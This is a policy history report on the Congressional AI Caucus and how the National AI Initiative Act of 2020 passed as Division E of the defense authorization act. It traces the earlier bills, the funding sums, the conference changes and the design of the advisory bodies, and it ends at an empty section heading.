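# The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020

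## The AI Caucus and its first proposals, 2017 to 2019

The United States government coordinates its research on artificial intelligence under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act). The Act became law on January 1, 2021, as Division E of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law to which Congress often attaches other bills. The Act created a White House office to run the effort, a committee of federal agencies to plan research jointly, and a committee of outside experts to advise the President.

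Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, wrote the House bill behind the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. They led the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee), which has jurisdiction over civilian research agencies. They introduced the bill with Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial...* (2020). McNerney and Olson co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (the AI Caucus), a group of House members who had been meeting since 2017 to learn about AI. The caucus's influence on the law is harder to determine than the list of cosponsors suggests, because the 2019 bills that most resemble the law came from members outside the caucus's leadership.

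### What a caucus can and cannot do

A caucus of this kind is a voluntary group of members of Congress with a shared interest. Eckman (2023) explains in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a Congressional Research Service study, that a caucus registers by sending the Committee on House Administration a letter with its name, purpose and list of officers. It must register again at the start of each two-year Congress. A registered caucus has no legal identity, office space or budget. Members may lend it their own staff or spend their own money on it, but they may not accept outside funds, goods or services to support it. Eckman counted 820 registered and unregistered groups across both chambers in 2021 and 2022, and some observers think their number has made them less significant.

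The House refers each new bill to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. Those committees can hold hearings on the bill, amend it in a meeting called a markup, and report it to the full House, none of which a caucus can do. According to Eckman, caucuses may help with issues that cut across committee boundaries, as AI did. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, complained in September 2019 that seven House committees divided technology issues among them. "It means that no committee is in charge of AI," he said at an event that the trade publication MeriTalk covered.

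Committees also write authorizations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012), an authorizing law creates or continues an agency or program and may name a sum for each year as guidance. The agency normally cannot commit funds to such a program until Congress passes a second law, an appropriation, which different committees write. Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing, so the distinction matters for every dollar figure in this report.

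### "Educate, then legislate"

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched the AI Caucus on May 24, 2017, with Olson as co-chair. According to the Congressional AI Caucus' announcement, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, Delaney "first founded" the group in 2015. The dates can both be right, because 2015 fell in the previous Congress and caucuses must register again in each new one, but the announcement mentions no activity before 2017. Olson was the only Republican listed. The five members besides the co-chairs were all Democrats: Jared Polis, Derek Kilmer, Anna Eshoo, André Carson and Debbie Dingell.

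The caucus's stated purpose was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and to help Americans benefit from it. Delaney thought AI could do a great deal of good but understood why people feared for their jobs. He said "step one" was to hear from the people building AI and from experts modeling its effects. Academics, officials and companies gave the caucus briefings, and the first event on its calendar was a congressional briefing that IBM hosted on June 28. Eckman records a standing criticism of caucuses, that they can win special interests undue attention. The AI Caucus was open to this criticism because it learned about the industry partly from companies in it.

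In December 2018, Olson and Delaney appeared together at an Axios event (2018). The same day, Olson paid tribute to Delaney in the Congressional AI Caucus' *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership* and cited the caucus motto, "Educate then Legislate." Delaney left the House when his term ended in January 2019, and McNerney replaced him as co-chair. By September 2019 the caucus had 24 members, and its co-chairs said at an event MeriTalk covered that their main aim was still to educate Congress.

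The meetings seem to have been well attended. In GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, McNerney said that most caucus meetings drew few people but that his averaged about 15 members of Congress, with staff "packed shoulder to shoulder" even on days when members usually fly home. Fear of job losses was one reason people came. These figures come from a co-chair, and the caucus's website offers little to check them against. In November 2020, the newest release on the Congressional AI Caucus' *Media* page was still Olson's farewell to Delaney, from almost two years earlier.

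McNerney wanted the government to set standards for data security and algorithmic bias, while Olson asked for a "soft, soft touch with regulation." Both co-chairs wanted more federal money for AI. Olson thought China might be outspending the United States four to one, but he declined to endorse any particular spending bill.

They also wanted federal agencies to work together on AI. The Defense Department had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and the Energy Department had announced its own AI office, but Olson saw little sign that such offices were coordinating. "Let's talk guys, no duplicates, spend our taxpayer dollars wisely," he said on a conference panel with McNerney on December 5, 2019, according to Federal Times' *Congress thinks departments need to coordinate on AI efforts* (2019). The article gives one counterexample, a joint effort by the Pentagon center and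 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Olson did not estimate how much work agencies were duplicating. Still, of the caucus's complaints in these years about how the government was organized, this was the most specific and the one that the 2020 law most directly addresses.

### The FUTURE of AI Act

The caucus leaders had introduced a bill long before that panel, about six months after the launch. On December 12, 2017, Delaney introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (H.R. 4625), with Olson and five Democrats as cosponsors: Ted Lieu, Ro Khanna, Emanuel Cleaver, Mark DeSaulnier and Mike Doyle. None of the five appears in the caucus's launch announcement. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey joined in introducing the legislation, according to the caucus's *Our Mission* page.

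Delaney's reason was that the United States had no national AI strategy while Japan, China and Canada did. "That struck me as a huge problem," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*. His bill would only have directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee. Bloomberg Law called this a first national framework "to oversee" the technology, which overstates the committee's powers. It could have held hearings, taken testimony and sent recommendations to Congress and the agencies, but it would have had no power to bind anyone.

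The Secretary would have appointed 19 voting members:

- five from universities or research;
- six from private industry, at least one of them from a small business;
- six from civil society, at least two of them from civil liberties or civil rights groups;
- two from labor organizations.

Leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would have advised on the choices. The Science Committee, which later wrote the successful bill, had no such role. The bill came closest to coordinating agencies by proposing nonvoting seats for officials from eight federal bodies, including the Departments of Labor and Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

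The committee was to advise on ten subjects. Several were economic: American competitiveness and investment, the workforce and the retraining of displaced workers, science and technology education, international cooperation and competition, opportunities in rural communities, and savings in government. The others were ethics training for technologists, open sharing of data and research, bias in machine learning, and accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. A separate list of topics for study added privacy and whether AI was advancing faster than consumer protection law.

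The bill called for advice on two kinds of AI, which was unusual in 2017. "Narrow" AI meant systems for particular applications, such as translation or self-driving vehicles. Artificial general intelligence meant a "notional future" system whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's across the range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviors. A system could outperform people at every kind of intellectual work and still not meet this definition if its emotional behavior fell short. The committee could have revised the definitions. The bill otherwise gave general intelligence no special treatment, and none of the ten subjects concerns the safety or control of such a system.

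The committee would have had 540 days from enactment to report to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary another 90 days to add recommendations, for a total of almost 21 months. The bill authorized no new money. The Commerce Department would have paid for the committee from existing funds, and private donors could have covered up to half of the committee's spending.

The House referred the bill to six committees, with Energy and Commerce first and the Science Committee among the other five. It went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. Foster's point about divided jurisdiction can explain only part of this, since most bills die in committee. A new version followed in 2020.

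### The 2019 proposals for a research program

By then the discussion had moved from studying AI to paying for research on it. In February 2019 President Trump issued an executive order establishing the American Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which called on agencies to coordinate and to invest more in AI research. *Policy Update* (2019), which the Washington lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates wrote for an academic audience, noted that the order did not call for additional funding or propose specific mechanisms. In June the administration released an updated research plan, which kept the seven strategies of a 2016 plan and added an eighth on partnerships with industry.

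Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, tried to supply both the funding and the mechanisms. On April 10, 2019, he and Tom Reed, a New York Republican, introduced the *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act* (2019), or GrAITR Act (H.R. 2202). Lewis-Burke said it was modeled on the National Quantum Initiative Act, a 2018 law that set up a coordinated federal program for quantum research. Lipinski's premise was close to Olson's complaint. According to the bill's opening section, several committees were already doing related work on AI, often with the same agency officials on more than one, and simpler reporting lines would help.

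The bill directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to establish or designate three bodies. A coordination office would serve as the point of contact for federal AI work. An interagency committee, led by the heads of the NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would set research priorities across the government. An advisory committee of outside experts would assess progress and report every four years, and would be exempt from the rule that ends federal advisory committees after a fixed time. The 2020 law includes all three bodies, with changes. The coordination office would have relied on contributions from other agencies, which was a weakness. The drafters evidently saw the risk, since they gave OSTP 90 days to report on whether the arrangement was adequate.

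NIST would develop measurements and standards. The NSF would fund research, education and up to five multidisciplinary centers, at least one of them devoted to bringing AI into schools. The Energy Department would run a research program, build computing systems that outside researchers could use where practicable, and support up to five centers of its own.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019) (S. 1558) on May 21. Much of its text is identical to Lipinski's bill. The senators added a study of the AI workforce, capped industry representatives at half of the advisory committee, and reserved one NSF center for a minority-serving institution. They also assigned the writing of the five-year strategic plan to the agencies. Lipinski's bill assigns it to the advisory committee, apparently by mistake, since the provision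 appears in the middle of a section about the interagency committee.

The larger difference was in funding. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act*, lists the amounts side by side.

| Authorized per year, fiscal 2020 to 2024 | GrAITR Act | Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | $90 million | $40 million |
| Energy Department | $225 million | $300 million |
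| Each NSF center (up to five) | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five-year total with all five NSF centers | $1.825 billion | $2.2 billion |

The sponsors' headline figures are not comparable, because the senators' $2.2 billion includes the NSF centers and Lipinski's $1.6 billion apparently does not. *Lipinski introduces bipartisan legislation to bolster U.S. leadership in AI research* (2019), his announcement as it appeared in Suburban Chicagoland, gives the $1.6 billion as a total "over 10 years." His bill authorized funds for five years, and the sum for NIST and the Energy Department alone came to $1.575 billion. (The ten years may come from the two successive five-year plans the bill required.) On a comparable basis, the gap between the bills was about $375 million.

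### Who stood behind the bills

The Senate bill came from a separate group, the Senate AI Caucus. Heinrich and Portman had founded it earlier in 2019, and Schatz was a founding member, as FedScoop's *Senate's new AI caucus will work toward responsible policy* reported. Defense Daily's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks To Invest $2.2 Billion In AI* called the bill the group's first legislation.

The GrAITR Act has no such visible link to the House caucus. Two members signed on after its introduction, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* page for H.R. 2202. Olson and McNerney did not sign on. The caucus's 2017 announcement does not name Lipinski, Reed, Fitzpatrick or Ryan, though any of them could have joined by the time it had 24 members. The House's register doesn't show whether they did, because it lists only officers.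 Each caucus keeps its own membership list, according to the Committee on House Administration's *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2018). McNerney was focusing on another bill, the AI in Government Act, which dealt with how agencies use the technology.

Both research bills stalled in committee, the GrAITR Act in the Science Committee and the senators' bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Heinrich also filed the full text of his bill as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal 2020, arguing in his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill* that AI would have national security implications. The attempt failed, but a year later a different AI bill became law as part of the NDAA.

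GovernmentCIO Media & Research reported after the December 2019 panel that Olson had introduced a bill to help agencies collaborate on AI, but it did not give the bill's name or number. None of the bills above fits. The FUTURE of AI Act was Delaney's and had lapsed, Olson had not cosponsored the GrAITR Act, and the article describes the AI in Government Act separately, as McNerney's bill. The closest match is H.R. 6216, which Olson cosponsored, but Johnson and Lucas introduced it in March 2020, three months after he spoke, so he may have been describing a draft.

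## From the Science Committee's bill to the defense act, 2020

Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216, the bill that became the Act, on March 12, 2020. The first to join them as cosponsors were the AI Caucus co-chairs, McNerney and Olson; Lipinski, whose GrAITR Act had stalled; and Randy Weber, a Texas Republican. Eleven more members signed on later, including Foster, who had complained that no committee was in charge of AI, and Eshoo, one of the caucus's seven original members. That brought the bill's sponsors to 11 Democrats and six Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB6216*.

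We could infer more about the caucus from its co-chairs' sponsorship if McNerney and Olson had no other tie to the Science Committee, because committee members often cosponsor their leaders' bills. The announcement from House Science Committee Republicans doesn't mention the caucus and identifies the two men only by party and state, so it doesn't establish whether they sat on the committee. Johnson thanked Lucas for developing the bill with her, and in July she described it as "language developed in our Committee" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA*, 2020).

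The Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* said that an AI research roadmap from the Computing Community Consortium had "heavily influenced and informed" the bill. The association had an interest in crediting its own field, but the caucus made no comparable claim of influence in the releases on its website.

The bill also had industry support from the start. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists endorsements from Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. IBM, the software company Workday and the trade group BSA all singled out the bill's provision for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

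### Five titles and $6.3 billion

The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), has five titles, or main parts:

- Title I told the President to establish a National AI Initiative, with an Initiative Office in OSTP, an Interagency Committee and an Advisory Committee. It also ordered a study of AI's effects on the workforce and another of the country's computing needs.
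- Title II created a network of research institutes, each working on one sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a problem common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness. Awards would last five years and agencies could renew them.
- Title III gave NIST two years to work with industry and others on the voluntary risk framework. NIST could not use it to require particular products or solutions.
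- Title IV covered NSF grants for AI research and education, including support for graduate students.
- Title V set up an Energy Department research program and told the department to make supercomputers at its national laboratories available.

Titles III, IV and V each authorized a sum for every fiscal year from 2021 to 2025.

| Fiscal year | NSF ($ million) | Energy Department ($ million) | NIST ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
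|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.00 | 200.00 | 64.00 | 1,132.00 |
| 2022 | 911.40 | 214.00 | 70.40 | 1,195.80 |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 228.98 | 77.44 | 1,263.39 |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 | 85.18 | 1,335.00 |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 | 93.70 | 1,410.92 |
| Five years | 4,796.25 | 1,150.14 | 390.72 | 6,337.11 |

The drafters seem to have chosen a starting figure for each agency and raised it by a fixed percentage each year: 5 percent for the NSF, 7 percent for the Energy Department and 10 percent for NIST. The NSF would get about three-quarters of the total.

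The $6.3 billion is nearly three times the $2.2 billion in the Senate's 2019 bill, but the difference in new money was probably smaller. The 2019 bills specified NSF funding only for new research centers. H.R. 6216 covered the agency's AI research and education in general, including through existing programs, so part of the $4.8 billion would likely have paid for work already under way at the NSF.

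Titles I and II authorized no funding of their own, so agencies would have to pay for the institutes from their other funds. Like the coordination office in Lipinski's bill, the Initiative Office would depend on staff and contributions from other agencies. OSTP would again have 90 days to tell Congress how much each agency would contribute.

### Into the defense bill

H.R. 6216 never received a vote of its own. LegiScan records no action after the House referred it to the Science Committee, though having only one committee should have made it easier to move than the FUTURE of AI Act, which was referred to six.

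The bill's text advanced through the House Armed Services Committee instead. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who had cosponsored H.R. 6216, offered an amendment based on it when the committee marked up the NDAA for fiscal 2021. The committee approved the defense bill 56 to 0 on July 1, after a 13-hour session, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Defense Policy Update* (2020).

By the time the NDAA reached the House floor on July 20, the AI measure was Division E. It was evidently a late addition, because the opening of the bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), says the act has "four divisions" but lists five. During the floor debate, the House added a proposal from Conor Lamb and Mike Garcia for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The House passed the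 NDAA on July 21 by 295 to 125, and the Senate passed its own version two days later by 86 to 14, according to *Legislative Roundup Congress Advances Plethora of S&T Provisions in NDAA* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The Senate's version had no equivalent of Division E, according to the Computing Research Association. The idea had support in the Senate, where the Commerce Committee had just approved a separate bill, S. 3891. That bill would have authorized six AI institutes at the NSF, with $50 million a year for five years, and given NIST a larger research role, but the Senate had not included it in its NDAA. When the Senate later took up the House's NDAA, it replaced the entire text with its own, according to the conferees' joint statement in Tax Notes' *Excerpts Available of Defense Authorization Act Summary*. Division E could then become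 law only if the conference, the negotiators who settle differences between the two chambers, put it back.

Division E was negotiated among many committees. CNAS's *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that it needed bipartisan approval from nearly 20. The reporting requirements are consistent with this. H.R. 6216 would have had the Interagency Committee send its annual report to two committees, House Science and Senate Commerce, but the final version requires it to report to 15, seven of them in the House.

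The defense bill was worth that trouble because few other bills were getting through. Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told the House that this was the only conference report it would vote on that session, and possibly the only one in two years. His remarks are in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020). The House approved the report 335 to 78 on December 8, and the Senate approved it 84 to 13 on December 11, according to CSET's *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* (2020).

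### The veto and the override

President Trump vetoed the NDAA on December 23. His main complaint was that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In The White House's *Presidential Veto Message to the House of Representatives for H.R. 6395* (2020), he also objected to:

- renaming military bases, which he called an attempt to "wash away history";
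- a cap on the military construction money he could use in a national emergency;
- an amendment that he said would slow the spread of 5G networks;
- limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea.

Trump's veto message does not mention AI. He had already given his reasons when he threatened a veto over the base names in July and over Section 230 in December. He had little cause to object to Division E, since his own 2019 executive order had similar aims.

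The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322 to 87. The Senate did the same on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech reported. Both votes were well above the required two-thirds. Congress had never before overridden a Trump veto.

These votes are almost no evidence of support for the AI program, which took up 63 pages of a 4,517-page bill. Smith praised the bill's work on AI when he opened the House debate, but he meant its provisions for the Pentagon. A better sign of the House's views on AI is a resolution on national AI strategy from Representatives Will Hurd and Robin Kelly. The House adopted it unanimously on December 8, the same day it approved the conference report. The resolution called for more investment in AI research, among other things, but it was only a statement of principles.

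Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, agreed with Trump about Section 230 but told the House that the issue "falls outside the jurisdiction of this bill" and deserved its own debate. A civilian research program at the NSF was not an obvious subject for a defense bill either, but unlike with Section 230, the committees responsible for it had agreed to include it.

### What changed between March and December

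Most of the final text is now a chapter of the United States Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The NSF and Energy Department sums are exactly the same as in H.R. 6216. For NIST, the blog Inside Global Tech gives a total of $400 million through 2025, which fits the original $390.72 million after rounding. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the annual NDAA provides no budget authority, although the blog says Congress "appropriated" this money. The conferees made the need for separate appropriations explicit for the research institutes, which agencies may now support only "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose."

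H.R. 6216 would have given the NSF and the Energy Department 18 months to start requiring an ethics statement from grant applicants. The statement could describe the research's benefits, its foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them. Officials would have had to consider the statement when reviewing the proposal, and could have denied the grant because of a poor one. The requirement may have reached well beyond AI, because the NSF version applied to "any proposal for funding," even though it appeared among the provisions on AI grants.

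Under the final law, the two agencies only have to report to Congress on options for requiring such statements from some or all applicants. Each report is due six months after the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine publish a study on the governance of computing research. The chapter sets no deadline for the study, so the reports have no fixed due date.

Johnson and Lucas did not explain this or any other change in their December statement on the conference report (House Science Committee Republicans, 2020). The legislation's text suggests that Congress wanted to hear from the National Academies before it imposed a rule. In March the NSF had only intended to commission a study, but by December it had an agreement for one. That would explain a delay, but universities or the agencies may also have resisted the requirement.

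H.R. 6216 listed ten areas of AI research that the NSF might fund. The last was "qualitative and quantitative forecasting of future capabilities, applications, and impacts." The conferees replaced the whole list with a short passage about trustworthy AI, scientific discovery and societal challenges. There is no sign that they were targeting forecasting in particular, since they also removed the NSF's entries on explaining AI decisions, reducing bias and making systems safe. They kept the Energy Department's separate list, which includes those three subjects. The NSF can still fund forecasting, because the areas on its list were only suggestions.

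The loss of the computing study mattered more, because H.R. 6216 had made it mandatory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have had a year to examine government-supported civilian computing resources at universities and federal laboratories. It would also have projected how much computing the public and private sectors would need over the next five years to train, test, audit and use AI systems, and recommended how to meet that need. In the final law, the section that had contained the study establishes the NAIRR task force instead. The task force was to plan a shared computing system for researchers, but it was not instructed to forecast demand across the economy.

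Congress also made two smaller cuts. The strategic plan no longer has to describe how agencies will track AI's contribution to economic growth, and the Interagency Committee's annual report, which covers budgets and research institutes, no longer has to assess whether agencies are carrying out the plan. The enacted chapter omits H.R. 6216's opening finding that the government "lacks clear understanding of the capabilities of artificial intelligence." These changes left the government with fewer ways to learn how fast AI was advancing and whether its own program was working. The Advisory Committee did keep its duty to advise on the state of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence.

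The Initiative gained a new purpose, which was to coordinate AI research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "to ensure that each informs the work of the others." The conferees dropped one of the four original purposes, which was to maximize the benefits of AI "for all American people."

H.R. 6216 had already given seats on the Interagency Committee to the Defense Department, its research agency DARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but it excluded the Defense Department from the agencies that could fund research institutes. The final law removed that exclusion. It also prohibits the Initiative from affecting intelligence agencies' sources and methods, directing their operations or changing the classification of their information.

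The conferees also weakened coordination. H.R. 6216 required 18 named agencies and offices, from NIST to the Department of Veterans Affairs, to be represented on the Interagency Committee. Under the final law, which names none, an agency joins only if its head and the director of OSTP both agree, so any department, including the Pentagon, can decline to take part.

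## What the law created and which caucus ideas it contains

An agency that joins the Interagency Committee takes on planning work but keeps control of its own research. The Act sets up a regular cycle of plans, budget proposals and reviews. In this cycle, the new bodies mostly advise the people who make the decisions.

### How the parts work together

The director of OSTP co-chairs the Interagency Committee with an official from the Commerce Department, the NSF or the Energy Department. The second chair rotates among these agencies every year. Section 5103 gave the committee until January 1, 2023, to write a strategic plan for federal AI research and requires updates at least every three years. The plan must set goals and priorities, and metrics for judging whether agencies meet them.

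The committee also proposes a joint AI budget each year, which is supposed to give the agencies enough money, in the right balance, to meet the plan's goals. The proposal goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget request and can change it. Congress then decides how much to appropriate. Within 90 days of the President's request, the committee must report to Congress on what each of the main agencies is spending.

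Under section 5104, the Advisory Committee reviews the program from outside. It compares progress with the plan's metrics and advises on whether the money is well distributed. Its first report was due within a year of enactment, and later reports are due at least every three years. The Interagency Committee must consider the Advisory Committee's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

Section 5102 gives the Initiative Office four duties:

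- provide technical and administrative support to both committees;
- serve as the point of contact on federal AI work;
- consult the public, including civil rights and disability rights groups;
- help agencies get access to technology and expertise that come out of the program.

These duties don't give the office authority to order an agency to do anything. It can't cancel a project, move money between agencies or decide which of two agencies should run a program. It also needs the agencies' cooperation to pay its own costs. Under H.R. 6216, OSTP would have estimated each agency's contribution. The Act instead calls for an "agreed summary" of contributions, which suggests that OSTP cannot bill an agency for more than it has accepted. The President can direct executive agencies, and OMB can leave a redundant program out of the budget request, but both had those powers before the Act.

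This falls well short of the "no duplicates" that Olson wanted. The Act's explicit rule against duplication, in section 5201, applies only to the new research institutes. An agency funding an institute must make sure that the institute's focus does not "substantially and unnecessarily duplicate" another institute's work. Olson's complaint was about the agencies' own AI offices, which the rule doesn't cover.

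Section 5201 lets the head of any agency fund an institute. Each institute must bring public and private organizations together, and all funding recipients must be based in the United States. The NSF links the institutes through the Artificial Intelligence Leadership Network, which coordinates research that concerns several of them.

Two other sections ordered studies. Section 5105 required the NSF to hire the National Academies to examine AI's effects on the workforce and report to Congress within two years, according to *National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce*, a summary on an online forum. Section 5106 set up the NAIRR task force.

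Section 5301 kept NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and section 5302 directs NIST to seek advice from outside experts, including specialists in social science, ethics and law. The conferees removed other language about developing "voluntary standards." The Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) offers only a guess at the reason, that the Senate Commerce Committee might be planning its own standards bill. A voluntary framework partly met the wishes of both McNerney, who had wanted federal standards, and Olson, who had wanted a light touch, although nothing shows that either man proposed it.

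The Initiative ends on January 1, 2031, ten years after the Act became law. H.R. 6216 had no end date. The sunset clause mentions only the Initiative, so NIST's framework, which is in a different chapter of the Code, would probably continue after that date. The Act authorized funding only through fiscal 2025.

### The Advisory Committee moves to Commerce

H.R. 6216 required the Secretary of Energy to set up the Advisory Committee and listed nine duties for it. Horn's amendment, in the House Armed Services Committee (2020) markup documents, named the same department and duties. The Act puts the Advisory Committee under the Secretary of Commerce and lists 13 duties. Congress therefore rewrote this section after July 1, 2020, most likely in conference.

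The FUTURE of AI Act of 2017 had also put its advisory committee under Commerce. By itself this is weak evidence of a connection, because the conferees gave Commerce a larger role elsewhere, and the Advisory Committee may have moved as part of the same shift. For example, H.R. 6216 included NIST among the agencies that could co-chair the Interagency Committee, and the Act replaced NIST with its parent department, Commerce.

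The new duties are much better evidence. Four are new items on the list, and a fifth adds international rules to an existing duty on cooperation with allies. H.R. 6216 had none of the language in the right-hand column below, but the 2017 bill had close matches for all of it.

| Subject | FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | "the possible effect of technological displacement" | "the possible consequences of technological displacement" |
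| Government operations | "streamline operations in various areas of government operations" | "streamline and enhance operations in various areas of government operations" |
| Legal accountability | "the responsibility for any violations of laws by an artificial intelligence system" | "the responsibility for any violations of existing laws by an artificial intelligence system" |
| International rules | "the compatibility of international regulations" | "the compatibility of international regulations" |
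| Rural communities | "serve or enhance opportunities in rural communities" | "enhance opportunities for diverse geographic regions," including rural ones |

The entry on government operations is the hardest to explain as a coincidence. Both versions use "operations" twice in one phrase, then list health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery in that order. The drafters must have been working from some version of the FUTURE of AI Act. The Act also requires geographic diversity among the committee's members, as the 2017 bill did but H.R. 6216 did not.

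### Which version of the bill?

Two new versions were before Congress in 2020. Olson and McNerney introduced H.R. 7559 on July 9, eight days after the Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill with Horn's amendment. The amendment already provided for an advisory committee, so Olson and McNerney may have wanted to change that committee's design. But according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020), their bill required the director of the NSF to set up the committee, which would advise the President, so it can't be the source of the move to Commerce.

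The Senate version, S. 3771, kept the committee under the Commerce Department, which makes it the likelier source for the law's choice of department. Cantwell, Young and Markey, who had helped introduce the 2017 legislation, sponsored the bill. *The FUTURE of AI Act*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, describes a committee much like the one in the 2017 bill, with 19 voting members and a report due within 18 months. The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3771 with an amendment on July 22, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

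The duties could have come from either bill. The Act goes beyond the 2017 wording in several places, mentioning urban and Tribal communities as well as rural ones, and job training for minorities. LegiScan's subject terms for H.R. 7559 include "minority employment" and "urban and suburban affairs and development," so Olson and McNerney had probably broadened the bill in similar ways before the conference. However, subject terms don't show how a provision was worded.

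The same goes for the Act's subcommittee on AI and law enforcement, which has no counterpart in the 2017 bill, H.R. 6216 or Horn's amendment. The subcommittee advises the President on four matters:

- bias, including whether government use of facial recognition needs more oversight;
- the security of data and police access to it;
- ways for government and industry to adopt AI for security or policing while limiting abuse;
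- legal standards that protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights.

LegiScan lists law enforcement as a subject of both 2020 bills, which makes them the leading candidates for the source of the law enforcement subcommittee. However, the summary from Cantwell's office mentions only a general power to create subcommittees. The Senate Commerce Committee may have added this one when it amended the bill. The Benton Institute's *Committee Approves Bills, Nominations* lists one amendment from Cantwell and two from Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, but doesn't describe them. The judiciary committees are another possible source. The Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Attorney General when setting up the Advisory Committee, and it sends the Advisory Committee's reports to both chambers' judiciary committees, neither of which H.R. 6216 required.

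The text shows that the FUTURE of AI Act shaped the Advisory Committee, but not that the AI Caucus persuaded anyone to use that bill. Even the 2017 wording came jointly from two House members and three senators. In 2020 the three senators were on the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat, so they were better placed than Olson and McNerney to get that committee's language into a Senate negotiating position.

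### What the committee lost

The Act doesn't say how many members the Advisory Committee should have, and it reserves no seats. The 2017 bill would have guaranteed two of 19 voting seats to labor and six to civil society, and S. 3771 still included labor representatives. Under the Act, members must represent a range of perspectives, and its list includes universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil rights groups, but not labor. The Secretary must consider recommendations from the defense and law enforcement communities when choosing members, but doesn't have to consider any from unions.

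The Secretary can still appoint a union representative, but the omission is odd because Congress had just told the advisory committee to advise on displaced workers. The advisory committee's reports go to ten congressional committees, but not to either chamber's labor committee.

The Act also covers privacy more narrowly than the 2017 bill did. The bill had asked for a study of privacy rights in general. In the Act, the full committee's duties refer only to "individual rights," and privacy is named only in the work of the law enforcement subcommittee. When S. 3771 cleared the Senate Commerce Committee, Markey said that "we cannot be in the dark" about AI's effects on work and privacy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. Bias was also a general subject in the 2017 bill. The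 Act makes it a specific duty only of the law enforcement subcommittee, although the conferees added the word to the issues that the Interagency Committee's strategic plan must cover.

The 2017 bill defined artificial general intelligence and provided for advice on it. H.R. 6216 and the Act both provided for advice on progress toward it but did not define it. This could be a caucus idea that reached the Science Committee early, but the wording is too different to tell.

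Horn's amendment went further than any of the caucus leaders' bills. It included a nonbinding statement that the government should prevent the creation of harmful AI systems, including general systems "that may become self-aware or uncontrollable." H.R. 6216 had no such statement when Johnson and Lucas introduced it, and the final law doesn't contain one.

### The NAIRR task force

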